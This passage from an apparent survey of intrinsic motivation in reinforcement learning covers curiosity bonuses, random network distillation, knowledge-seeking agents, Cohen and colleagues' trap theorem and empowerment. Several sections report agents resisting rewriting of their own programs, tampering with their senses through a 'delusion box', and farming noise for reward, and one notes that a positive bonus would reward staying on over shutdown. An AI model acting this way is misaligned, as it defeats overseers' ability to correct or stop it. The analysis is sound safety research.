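*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) later described a trap of this kind in an ordinary Atari game, Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite. Leaving and re-entering a maze moves the banks to random places. The curious agent kept driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite because it could predict neither the new bank locations nor the explosions. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the area of the maze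 it covered fell sharply. A rising score in the Atari experiments therefore does not always mean that the agent is exploring.

### Random network distillation

A largely overlapping team proposed a different prediction problem, one whose answer is never random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, compute the bonus in three steps:

1. They create a target network $f$ with random parameters and never train it. It turns each screen $x$ into a list of numbers that has no particular meaning.
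2. They train a predictor network $\hat{f}$ to produce the same numbers, using the screens the agent has visited.
3. The agent's bonus for a screen is the predictor's remaining error, $\lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$.

The predictor does well on screens similar to those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so the bonus measures novelty even when images never repeat exactly. A forward model can fail because it has seen too few examples, because the outcome is random, or because it lacks the information or capacity to predict the outcome. Only the first cause indicates novelty. The other two don't apply here, because the target network always gives the same output for the same screen and the predictor can in principle represent it.

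In theory, the predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible input, which would end the bonus everywhere. To check this, the team trained the predictor on images of handwritten zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on new images of the other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit grew, so it did track familiarity.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) offers a more recent explanation of why the method works. The random network acts as an initial guess that experience gradually corrects. Where the agent has little experience, part of the guess remains, and the value function adds up what remains along the agent's possible future path. This makes the agent optimistic about places it has not explored.

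Combining the bonus with the task reward raised the end-of-episode problem again. The bonus should continue past game over, because a room the agent has never seen is just as new in the next game. The paper gives the example of a player considering a risky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. She might never try it if game over wiped out all her future rewards. The task reward has to stop at game over, though, or the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

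Because returns add up, the network can estimate future task reward and future bonuses with separate value heads, or outputs, $V_E$ and $V_I$. The agent uses their sum, $V = V_E + V_I$. Each head can have its own discount factor and its own treatment of game over. In the experiments, agents found more rooms when the bonus continued through game over, but two heads did no better than one when both rewards stopped there.

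### Montezuma's Revenge

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and opens doors while avoiding skulls, lasers and disappearing bridges. The first level has 24 rooms, and even an expert must go hundreds of steps between rewards. The game repeated the agent's previous action at random moments so that the agent could not rely on a memorised sequence of moves.

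Agents trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. They earned points as a side effect, because reaching new rooms requires picking up keys. Their scores were not consistently high, since an agent has no reason to repeat an interaction once it has become familiar. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus and the task reward together, and compared their average scores on six games where rewards are hard to find:

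| Game | Random network distillation | No bonus | Forward-model error bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The forward-model agent did worse on Montezuma's Revenge than an agent with no bonus. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Because its actions were randomly repeated, it could not predict whether one more step would carry it across the boundary, so it could keep earning a bonus for prediction error there.

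Random network distillation also has limits. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key can be used only once. The final room lies behind two doors, so a player must leave two easier doors closed and save the keys to finish. The agent rarely did this, because opening an easy door gave an immediate reward. Keys are resources in the sense of Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists, but the drive for novelty did not lead this agent to conserve them. One long run did visit all 24 rooms and pass the level, scoring 17,500.

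These scores date from 2018 and took about two billion frames of play in most experiments, so they don't show what agents can do now. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, traced two weaknesses to the fixed target. The bonus fades as the predictor learns to match the target, and small differences between screens barely affect it. They trained the target network too, and report completing the first level. They believed that no agent using intrinsic motivation had done so before, but the 2018 run had.

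*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) uses curiosity for the more modest task of finding interesting stretches of gameplay, rewarding an agent for reaching screens unlike any it has stored. The agents often learned a single route to one high-reward event, such as entering a new map, so the search runs several rounds of training to find others.

### Remedies for noise

Random network distillation removes randomness from the prediction problem, but the screens the agent sees can still be random. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Mario and Space Invaders an action that replaced the next frame with a photograph from a large collection. Each photograph was a new input to the predictor, so the random network distillation agent got stuck repeating that action, as did the agent with inverse-model features.

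Their remedy was to estimate the noise and subtract it. The forward model predicts both the next image and the size of its own error, $\hat{\sigma}^2$, and the bonus is the squared error minus a multiple of $\hat{\sigma}^2$. An agent with this bonus largely ignored the photographs. In Bank Heist, it covered more of the maze but scored fewer points. When there was no television, it did worse than the other two methods. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimate may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where a curious agent spends its time.

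Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward learning progress instead. A second network, $g$, predicts how large the forward model's error would have been before its latest update, and the bonus is the improvement since then:

$$r = g(s,a) - \varepsilon_{\text{new}}(s')$$

Here ε is the logarithm of the forward model's mean squared error. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. This is weaker than their description of the bonus as a monotone indicator of information gain, which means that the two rise together.

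The test used a simulated car in a valley and measured the share of possible positions and speeds that each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several forward models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
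| Forward error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Noise reduced exploration least with learning progress, but several other methods explored more without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was also small, given only five runs and a standard deviation of almost 15 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, learning progress reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

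Learning progress is difficult to measure. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested the simplest version, which compares the error just before and just after a single update. One update can reduce the error anywhere, even where there is only noise, so the agent sometimes explored less than one that moved at random. Hou and colleagues had proved that comparing against one earlier model can give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something, which is why their second network predicts an average. Learning progress is even harder to measure for networks that learn from their input sequence without changing their parameters. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) argues that the prediction errors of such a network cannot in general yield learning progress, because the calculation requires testing the model on events it has already seen.

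Penalising noise everywhere can also keep an agent from passing through it to reach something worth learning. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) therefore drops the penalty when the agent's near future contains enough to learn.

Making agents more patient does not solve the problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an environment with a display whose randomness the agent already understands. Agents that maximise prediction-based rewards prefer to keep the display running, even as the discount factor approaches 1, because an agent that plans further ahead counts more of the display's future rewards.

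### Self-preservation or the pull of rare states

The agents' avoidance of death resembles self-preservation, which is on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists of convergent instrumental goals. The designers did not reward survival, but an agent that dies sees less that is new, so staying alive helps it earn the curiosity bonus. The built-in drive for information thus produced another of these goals as a by-product. But "death" in these games only returns the agent to the beginning, and it keeps playing, learning and collecting bonuses. Avoiding death is therefore closer to avoiding a replay of familiar parts of the game than to resisting shutdown.

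The agents trained with random network distillation behaved differently. Once they had all the task rewards they could reliably collect, they often began what Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. In Pitfall! they behaved similarly. The team suggests that dangerous states may be rare in the agent's experience because they are difficult to reach, so these states still produce a bonus after safer ones no longer do.

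Changes in the bonus during a single game support this explanation. The bonus rose sharply when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, passed an obstacle or picked up an object, and also when it lost a life. An agent with a general aversion to being destroyed would have no reason to keep returning to the skull after the points ran out.

The reward setup also gave the agents less reason to avoid danger. They had two value heads, and dying cut off the task reward but not the bonus, which continued into the next game. By the time the dancing began, little task reward remained within reach, so an agent that lost a life gave up hardly any.

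Seeking rare states can therefore explain both habits. The agent avoids the start of the game because it is familiar, and returns to the moments around a skull because they are unusual. The comparison is loose, because the two groups of agents had different bonuses and only the second group also received the score. The evidence for the dancing also comes from watching agents play. A better test would restart the game in a new room after every death. An agent that seeks novelty should then start dying on purpose, while one that values its own continuation should not.

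Neither habit shows that the policy itself represents novelty. It might only have learned to jump when a skull is near, because jumping there kept earning a bonus.

The end-of-episode signal matters more for an agent that someone could really switch off. A permanent shutdown ends the return, as the signal does, so the agent would lose all the future reward it expected, not just the difference in expected reward between two places in a game. A bonus that is never negative would reward staying on, even if the agent had nothing left to explore but noise.

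## Agents whose only goal is knowledge

The behavior of the game-playing agents could not show what they were pursuing, since a policy may collect a curiosity bonus without representing novelty. Theorists have avoided this problem by defining agents that explicitly pursue knowledge. Such an agent holds explicit beliefs about its world, calculates how much it can expect to learn from each possible plan, and follows the plan with the highest expected learning. Nobody can build this agent exactly, because the calculation would need unlimited computing power, but mathematicians can prove how it would behave, including when it would stop exploring.

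### Beliefs about every possible world

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it keeps a list of candidates. Each candidate $\nu$ is a complete rule for how the world responds to actions, and its weight $w_\nu$ is the agent's degree of belief in it. To predict its next observation $e$, the agent takes a weighted average of the candidates' predictions:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(e)$$

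This average is a Bayesian mixture. After each observation, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, so a candidate gains weight if it gave the observation a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

A coin is either fair or two-headed, with a weight of 1/2 on each possibility. The mixture gives heads a probability of 0.75. Seeing heads would lower the weight on "fair" to 1/3, and seeing tails would raise it to 1.

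The best-known agent that plans with a weighted list of possible environments is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a maximally intelligent reinforcement learner. Its list contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on those that need only a short program, and it plans for reward. Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) keeps the weighted list but removes the reward, so its agent needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world as well as possible.

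### Seeking surprise and seeking information

Orseau's original agent is an entropy seeker. Its utility is high for observations that the mixture found improbable, and in one variant it equals $-\log_2 \xi(e)$. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced it with an information seeker, whose utility is the drop in the entropy of its own beliefs:

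$$u = H(w_{\text{before}}) - H(w_{\text{after}})$$

The reduction in the agent's uncertainty, averaged over the observations it thinks possible, equals the Kullback–Leibler formula for information gain. For a single observation the reduction can be negative, because some observations leave the agent less sure.

Suppose the agent can flip either the doubtful coin or another coin that it knows to be fair.

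| | Coin known to be fair | Coin that is fair or two-headed |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next flip | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.31 bits |

The entropy seeker prefers the coin it knows to be fair, because no coin is harder to predict. It will flip that coin forever and never learn about the other one. The information seeker picks the coin it is unsure about. The flip of that coin has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, but 0.5 bits would remain on average even if the agent knew which kind of coin it was, so only the other 0.31 bits count as information.

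If every candidate world is deterministic, no such noise exists. An agent that can't predict what comes next must be unsure which world it is in, so seeking surprise amounts to seeking knowledge. This equivalence can still fail if worlds may stop sending observations, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. In their example, one action tells two worlds apart but produces an observation only a tenth of the time, while another produces the same observation in both worlds half of the time. The entropy seeker scores the informative action at 0.43 and the useless one at 0.5, so it picks the useless one. Rescaling the mixture's probabilities to sum to 1 removes the error.

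Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built approximate versions of these agents and put them in small mazes. The agents planned six steps ahead and could sense only whether the neighbouring squares were walls. One square gave rewards at random. In the case where the agents knew everything except the location of that square, the entropy seekers stayed there once they found it, because the random rewards were the only thing in the maze they still could not predict. The information seeker had nothing left to learn after finding it, so it wandered at random.

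When the agents were also unsure of the maze's layout, the information seeker did much better than the entropy seekers. In the run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, the information seeker found the reward square by chance early on, ignored the rewards and went on to cover more than 90% of the maze in 440 steps. What these agents count as knowledge therefore depends on which candidate environments the designer gives them.

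### What the proofs guarantee

A Bayesian agent with AIXI's weights learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but in general not of those it doesn't take. It can settle into a routine and stay wrong about everything outside that routine.

Leike and Hutter report that in any deterministic computable world, two knowledge-seeking agents, the entropy seeker and the information seeker, approach the performance of the best possible agent with the same goal. The information seeker also learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. Orseau and colleagues prove this for worlds with randomness too. They also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, as one would expect, since an agent stuck in a trap has little more to learn.

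These guarantees put no limit on how long the learning takes. Leike and Hutter prove that an ordinary computer can approach a nearly optimal knowledge seeker, in that its successive guesses at the right action eventually stop changing. However, the computer has no way to detect when they have stopped.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what happens when an agent can tamper with its own senses. They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box". Everything the inner environment sends passes through the box before it reaches the agent. The box changes nothing at first, but at every step the agent may give it a program that rewrites the observation.

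A reward-seeking agent uses the box because its reward arrives as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Let $P$ be its belief that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

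$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of it, while one that already earns 0.9 may wait until it is about 91% sure.

An agent whose goal is to observe something, such as a certain message, uses the box to produce that observation. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns 1 for every correct prediction, programs the box to send something completely predictable. A reward-seeking agent can leave the rest of its observations intact, but the prediction-seeking agent has to replace all of them, so it no longer observes its environment.

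A knowledge seeker gains little from observations it writes itself. Its utility rises as it rules out candidate worlds, and these observations can show at most that its world contains a delusion box. Many different worlds contain one, and to tell them apart the agent has to look at what the inner environment is sending. Ring and Orseau conclude that it "will not consistently use the delusion box", though it may still try the box a few times.

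They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", which are weaker than proofs. The argument about the knowledge seeker covers an agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. In deterministic worlds, their knowledge seeker is also an entropy seeker. If it had a source of real randomness, it would not need a box, because it could keep flipping a fair coin, much as the curious maze agent kept changing channels on its television.

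An agent does not have to value knowledge to resist the delusion box. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends computing utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its raw observations. Such an agent could work out that the box changes its observations without changing the world. This defence needs an accurate model, but an agent without one would have more basic problems, such as harming itself by accident.

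### Survival and self-modification

Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by storing each agent's program inside the environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. For comparison they defined a survival agent, which earns 1 at every step as long as its program is unchanged.

In a simplified case, where the reward seeker's program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that sets the box to show zero reward, the reward seeker behaves exactly like the survival agent. The original collects the maximum reward for as long as nobody replaces it, so it only has to prevent its replacement. The agent whose goal is to see a message may first try to make it safe to use the box by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction seeker has a worse dilemma, because watching for danger means letting in observations it may fail to predict.

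The knowledge seeker also protects its program, since a rewritten agent would no longer choose actions that teach it anything. But it gets no reward for survival alone. Staying alive and unmodified are convergent instrumental goals of the kind that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, and they follow from a final goal that includes neither. The survival agent explores poorly by comparison. If an action once deleted its program for a single step, the agent may never try that action again, and so never discover that the action has become harmless.

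Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it alone does what its designers specified. This is a reason to think the agent would not cheat, but not that its experiments would be harmless, so any claim that a curious AI would spare humanity needs a separate argument.

### Why the drive runs down

An information seeker's total reward has a ceiling, and the proof takes one line. Write $H_t$ for the entropy of the agent's beliefs after $t$ observations. The utility at step $t$ is $H_{t-1} - H_t$, and when the steps are added up, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

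$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (H_{t-1} - H_t) = H_0 - H_T \le H_0$$

Entropy over a list of candidates can't be negative, so the agent can never gain more information than it lacked at the start. If the reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, the same limit applies to the total reward the agent expects.

The agent can learn at most 1 bit in total from the doubtful coin. After ten flips it has gained 0.994 bits on average, which leaves less than 0.01 bits to gain from all later flips. The entropy seeker, with its fair coin, receives 1 bit of reward on every flip indefinitely. More generally, an agent that starts with 100 bits of uncertainty can expect at most 1,000 steps on which its expected gain is 0.1 bits or more.

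Those expectations rest on the agent's own beliefs, which may be badly wrong. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use a looser bound for the true world, the initial entropy divided by the weight the agent first gave to the truth. An agent that initially thought the truth very unlikely can stay curious much longer.

The initial entropy also has to be finite. With an infinite list of candidates it may not be, so Cohen and colleagues choose starting weights that make it finite. The ceiling doesn't apply to continuous quantities. If a coin could have any bias between 0 and 1, the expected gain from another flip after n flips shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The total gain still grows without limit, but each doubling of the number of flips adds only about half a bit. This is also why the maze agent kept learning from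 squares it had already visited.

So curiosity of this kind fades in a world whose rules stay fixed, but the agent isn't necessarily safe afterward. The information seeker that knew its maze wandered at random because it valued every move equally. If the maze had contained traps whose effects the agent already understood, it would have walked into one as readily as anywhere else. An information seeker avoids traps because they would stop it from learning more, and this agent had nothing more to learn.

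### The trap theorem

Theorists have also used information seeking as a tool for reward-maximizing agents, because AIXI can stop exploring too soon. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or possibly 0 forever. On a scale where 1 means perfect reward forever, trying the uncertain button at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed try at step 100, trying again is worth less than 0.46, so a rational agent gives up, even if the button starts giving reward at step 101.

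BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, starts a period of information seeking whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), considers exploratory expeditions of many lengths and is more likely to start one the more it expects to learn. Both are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable world their expected reward approaches the best still possible from their current situation, though BayesExp's does so only on average over time.

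Cohen and colleagues prove that any agent with this property is in trouble. The proof has two steps:

1. The agent tries everything. Take any plan that a program could carry out, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries the plan there exactly n times and then never again. Some computable world matches the real one up to that point, but in it the next try brings perfect reward for ever. The agent would act the same way in that world and miss the prize, so it would not be optimal there. An agent that is optimal in every computable world must therefore try the plan infinitely often.
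2. The risks accumulate. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At ε = 1%, that is 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000.

With probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or eventually stops having recognisable opportunities to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second kind of agent incapacitated, and compare it to a mental hospital patient who is not allowed pens. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it, and so accepted that he might be missing out.

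Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always get back to any state it has left. This assumption holds closely enough in the Atari games, because dying returns the player to the start.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof relies on one explicit assumption about the real world, called No Heaven, that no course of action leads to nearly perfect reward forever. This assumption seems mild, and the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything whether or not it holds.

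The agent's risk-taking comes mostly from the requirement that it be optimal in every computable world. To meet that requirement, it must take seriously the possibility that the thousandth jump off a cliff leads to paradise. A person would give that possibility almost no weight and stop, and so would AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues call AIXI's behaviour reasonable in light of their result. A commenter in an online discussion titled *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* suggested a weaker requirement, such as matching the best of a limited class of simple strategies that leaves out "just pick the absolute best answer".

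"Incapacitated" is also a broad word. It would cover an agent that permanently fenced off every cliff, even if its designers wanted that. Cohen and colleagues answer that an advanced agent in the real world could not lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities. This is convincing for a person but less clearly so for software with copies elsewhere. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem covers any event. The theorem also gives no timescale, so a machine with a limited working life might be retired before it is destroyed or incapacitated.

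Despite the paper's title, curiosity for its own sake does not kill the agent. The theorem applies to agents with guaranteed reward in every world, and an agent that seeks only information has no such guarantee. As long as it has much to learn, it has a reason to stay out of traps. Inq uses the same kind of curiosity, but only in expeditions of limited length. Each expedition is planned to maximise information before a deadline, so the plan ignores what a fatal experiment would make the agent lose afterwards.

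### Exploring with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues review approaches to safe exploration, which include penalising risk, copying an expert, practising in simulation and taking only actions the agent can probably undo. They think the field first needs to decide what it can guarantee, and offer an agent called Mentee as an example.

Mentee plans for reward using its own beliefs, but it explores only by letting a mentor, who might be a human, choose the action. The more information Mentee expects to gain about the world and about the mentor's habits, the more likely it is to defer. Because that information is finite, the probability of deferring falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, provided it does not plan further and further ahead over time.

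Mentee was tested on a 10×10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that took away 30 points per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than the mentor, BayesExp, Inq and a third asymptotically optimal agent, while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Because the mentor knew every trap, the test mainly shows that Mentee can use help from a well-informed mentor and then outperform it.

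Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. Letting the mentor veto dangerous actions would be better if the mentor could always recognise them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that it could in complex environments, where a mentor may avoid a fatal sequence of actions only because nobody would think of trying it.

### VIME and approximate information gain

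The idea of rewarding information gain is older than Orseau's agents, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces it to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995. Real agents can't keep a list of every computable world, but the paper notes that variational inference, a way of approximating beliefs that are too complicated to compute, can help with information gain and several other intrinsic motivations.

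The best-known method along these lines is VIME, short for variational information maximizing exploration, which Rein Houthooft, Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2016. Its candidates are all the possible settings of one neural network, which serves as the forward model. Instead of a single number for each of the network's parameters, VIME keeps a bell curve with a mean and a width. After new experience it adjusts the curves to fit the data, and the bonus is the distance that they moved:

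$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\text{new}}(\theta) \,\Vert\, q_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big)$$

If the mean of one parameter's curve moves from 0 to 0.5 and its width shrinks from 1 to 0.8, that parameter contributes about 0.24 bits. An unexpected outcome that leaves the model's parameters unchanged produces no reward, which is how the method is meant to resist noise.

VIME's beliefs are about the parameters of a network, and very different parameters can make the same predictions, so those beliefs may change even when the agent has learned nothing about the world. The theory's limit on total information also doesn't carry over, because the parameters are continuous and the updates are inexact.

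The proofs about knowledge seekers don't apply to a policy trained with VIME either. A knowledge-seeking agent calculates beforehand what it would learn, whereas VIME only rewards the policy for information it has already found.

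## Agents rewarded for control over their future

An agent rewarded for empowerment, unlike a knowledge seeker, still has an incentive to act after it has learned how its world works. Several research groups have built empowerment-rewarded agents in simulation, and their experiments show how the agents use control when it serves no task.

### Origins in biology

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in two 2005 papers. They were looking for a motive that evolution might have given animals. Natural selection, like a sparse reward, gives very little feedback, so evolution could hardly have prepared animals for every situation separately. A general motive to stay in control might work in many situations. Their examples of things that increase control were money in a bank account, status in a group of chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around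 a bacterium.

In *Empowerment*, a survey of the early research, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would immediately say yes, without imagining their lives with and without one. They treat preparedness as a rough guide to long-term fitness, and empowerment as a measure of how prepared an agent is. They also hypothesise, without claiming proof, that animals with no particular goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and that evolution tends to increase it.

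The formula comes from communications engineering, where the capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry reliably. Here the agent's actions are the signal sent and its later perceptions are the signal received, so influence that the agent cannot perceive does not count. The capacity measures only what the agent could send, so the agent never has to take the actions.

### Exact values in small worlds

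In a world without chance, every sequence of actions leads to one definite state, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. If chance plays a part, some actions are more reliable than others, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best way to mix them:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action, measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its own outcomes and the average outcomes of the whole mixture.
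3. Multiply the action's probability by 2 raised to that divergence, rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose one button opens a left door, another opens a right door, and a third opens one of the two at random. If the agent presses them equally often, the mutual information between button and door is 0.67 bits. The random button's outcomes match the average, so its divergence is 0, while the other two buttons each have a divergence of 1 bit. One update changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which raises the mutual information to 0.8 bits, and a second raises it to 0.89. With further updates it approaches 1 bit as the random button's probability approaches 0.

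The calculation quickly becomes too large. An agent with 12 actions that looks 15 steps ahead has about 15 million billion sequences to check. For deterministic worlds, Salge and colleagues instead tried 1,000 random sequences and counted the different end points. A place that one sequence in 100 reaches will almost certainly turn up, but a place that one in 10,000 reaches has only about a 10% chance. The estimate therefore favours places with many routes to them. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the agent can still reach such a place if one route is blocked.

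### The inverse-model bound

Counting end points fails when the agent sees camera images and has no exact model of its world. In 2015, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende showed how to estimate empowerment with neural networks instead. Their method uses an inverse model, the kind of network that Pathak and colleagues trained to predict which action led from one image to the next.

Let $\omega(a \mid s)$ be a trial distribution over actions in state $s$, separate from the agent's policy. The derivation has four steps:

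1. Mutual information is symmetric, so what the action reveals about the outcome equals what the outcome reveals about the action:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

2. Write both entropies as averages, where $p(a \mid s,s')$ is the true probability that action $a$ was the one that led from $s$ to $s'$:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a \mid s,s') - \log \omega(a \mid s)\big]$$

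3. Nobody knows $p$ without a model of the world, so bring in an inverse model $q(a \mid s,s')$ by adding and subtracting its logarithm:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a \mid s,s') - \log \omega(a \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q)\big]$$

4. The Kullback–Leibler term is never negative, so leaving it out can only lower the total:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a \mid s,s') - \log \omega(a \mid s)\big]$$

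The agent can compute the right-hand side from experience. It acts, observes the result, and checks how much probability the inverse model gave to the action it took.

Improving $q$ brings the estimate closer to the true mutual information. Improving $\omega$ brings the mixture of actions closer to the most informative one in the current state, which the definition of empowerment requires. Improving the policy takes the agent to states where it can control more.

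In the hub with four reliable exits, suppose $\omega$ chooses among them equally. A perfect inverse model gives the right exit a probability of 1, so the bound is $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$ bits. A model that gives the right exit a probability of only 0.5 produces a bound of 1 bit, though the agent has just as much control. In the dead end, where all four actions do nothing, the best model can only give each action a probability of 0.25, so the bound is 0.

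Estimates of this kind depend on sampling, and reliable ones can need a number of samples that grows exponentially. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, avoided sampling. They trained networks to turn images and action sequences into lists of numbers, arranged so that the future state is a linear function of the actions plus noise. For a channel of that form the capacity has a direct formula:

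$$C = \max_{p_1,\dots,p_n} \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \log(1 + \sigma_i p_i), \qquad \sum_i p_i = P$$

Each σ is the strength of the actions' influence in one direction, and each p is the share of a fixed budget $P$ spent on that direction. The standard water-filling procedure finds the best split, which gives the most to the strongest directions. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, with empowerment as the only reward. The agent learned to swing the pendulum up from hanging and balance it upright, where a small push can lead to the most varied futures.

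### Why control is not exploration

According to the survey, empowerment does not aim at exploration. An agent rewarded for empowerment that knows little about its world but has many options where it is will stay there, whereas a curious agent would leave.

Uncertainty can keep an empowerment agent away from new places. The agent calculates empowerment from its own model, which may predict random outcomes in a region it has hardly visited, and this randomness lowers the estimate. Salge and colleagues note that the agent would gain more control in the long run by exploring the region and correcting its model, but the formula doesn't reward this. An agent that moves only when the next state scores higher can also get stuck on a minor peak when a better place is a few steps away. Randomness in Salge and colleagues' sampling method helped their agents escape such peaks.

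Information matters to control in one respect. Suppose an agent can move in four directions on an endless grid. If it knows its position, it can predict where each move will take it and has 2 bits of empowerment. If it has no idea where it is, it can't predict what it will perceive after any move, and its empowerment is zero. An agent that planned to raise its empowerment would therefore have an instrumental reason to find out where it was, even without a reward for knowledge.

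### An agent that rebuilds its world

The 2014 block-world experiment used a small three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft. The agent could move in four directions, pick up or place a block in any of six neighbouring positions, destroy the block it carried, or do nothing. On each turn, it sampled 1,000 sequences of 15 steps from the state each action would lead to, then chose the action that left the most places within reach. The agent knew the rules of the world perfectly and did not have to learn anything.

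Salge and colleagues gave the agent three bodies and let each act for 1,000 turns in a world three blocks wide and three deep. One body could climb a single block, one could not climb at all, and one could fly. The climber dug down and used the earth to build staircases. The flyer destroyed the blocks in the middle of the world because they were only obstacles to it. The non-climber usually stayed where it was. Each world suited the body that had shaped it better than it suited the other two, except that the non-climber had poor options in every world.

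Lava was added to test survival. Contact with lava killed the agent, and a dead agent's moves had no effect, so its empowerment was zero. When a stream of lava divided the world, the agent usually fetched a block, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It did this without planning to build a bridge, because carrying a block gave it more options than not carrying one, and placing the block gave it more again. In a further test the lava spread across the surface every five turns, and no agent died in about 50 trials. Most built a small island to stand on, while others sealed themselves in a cave and dug tunnels, or stopped the flow with dams and trenches.

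The agent had no task, so it had no use for any of this control. The clearest example is the non-climber. Its empowerment estimate included the places it could reach by digging down, but it never dug, because it could not have climbed back out and would have had fewer options. A variant called sustainable empowerment would count only the places from which the agent could return.

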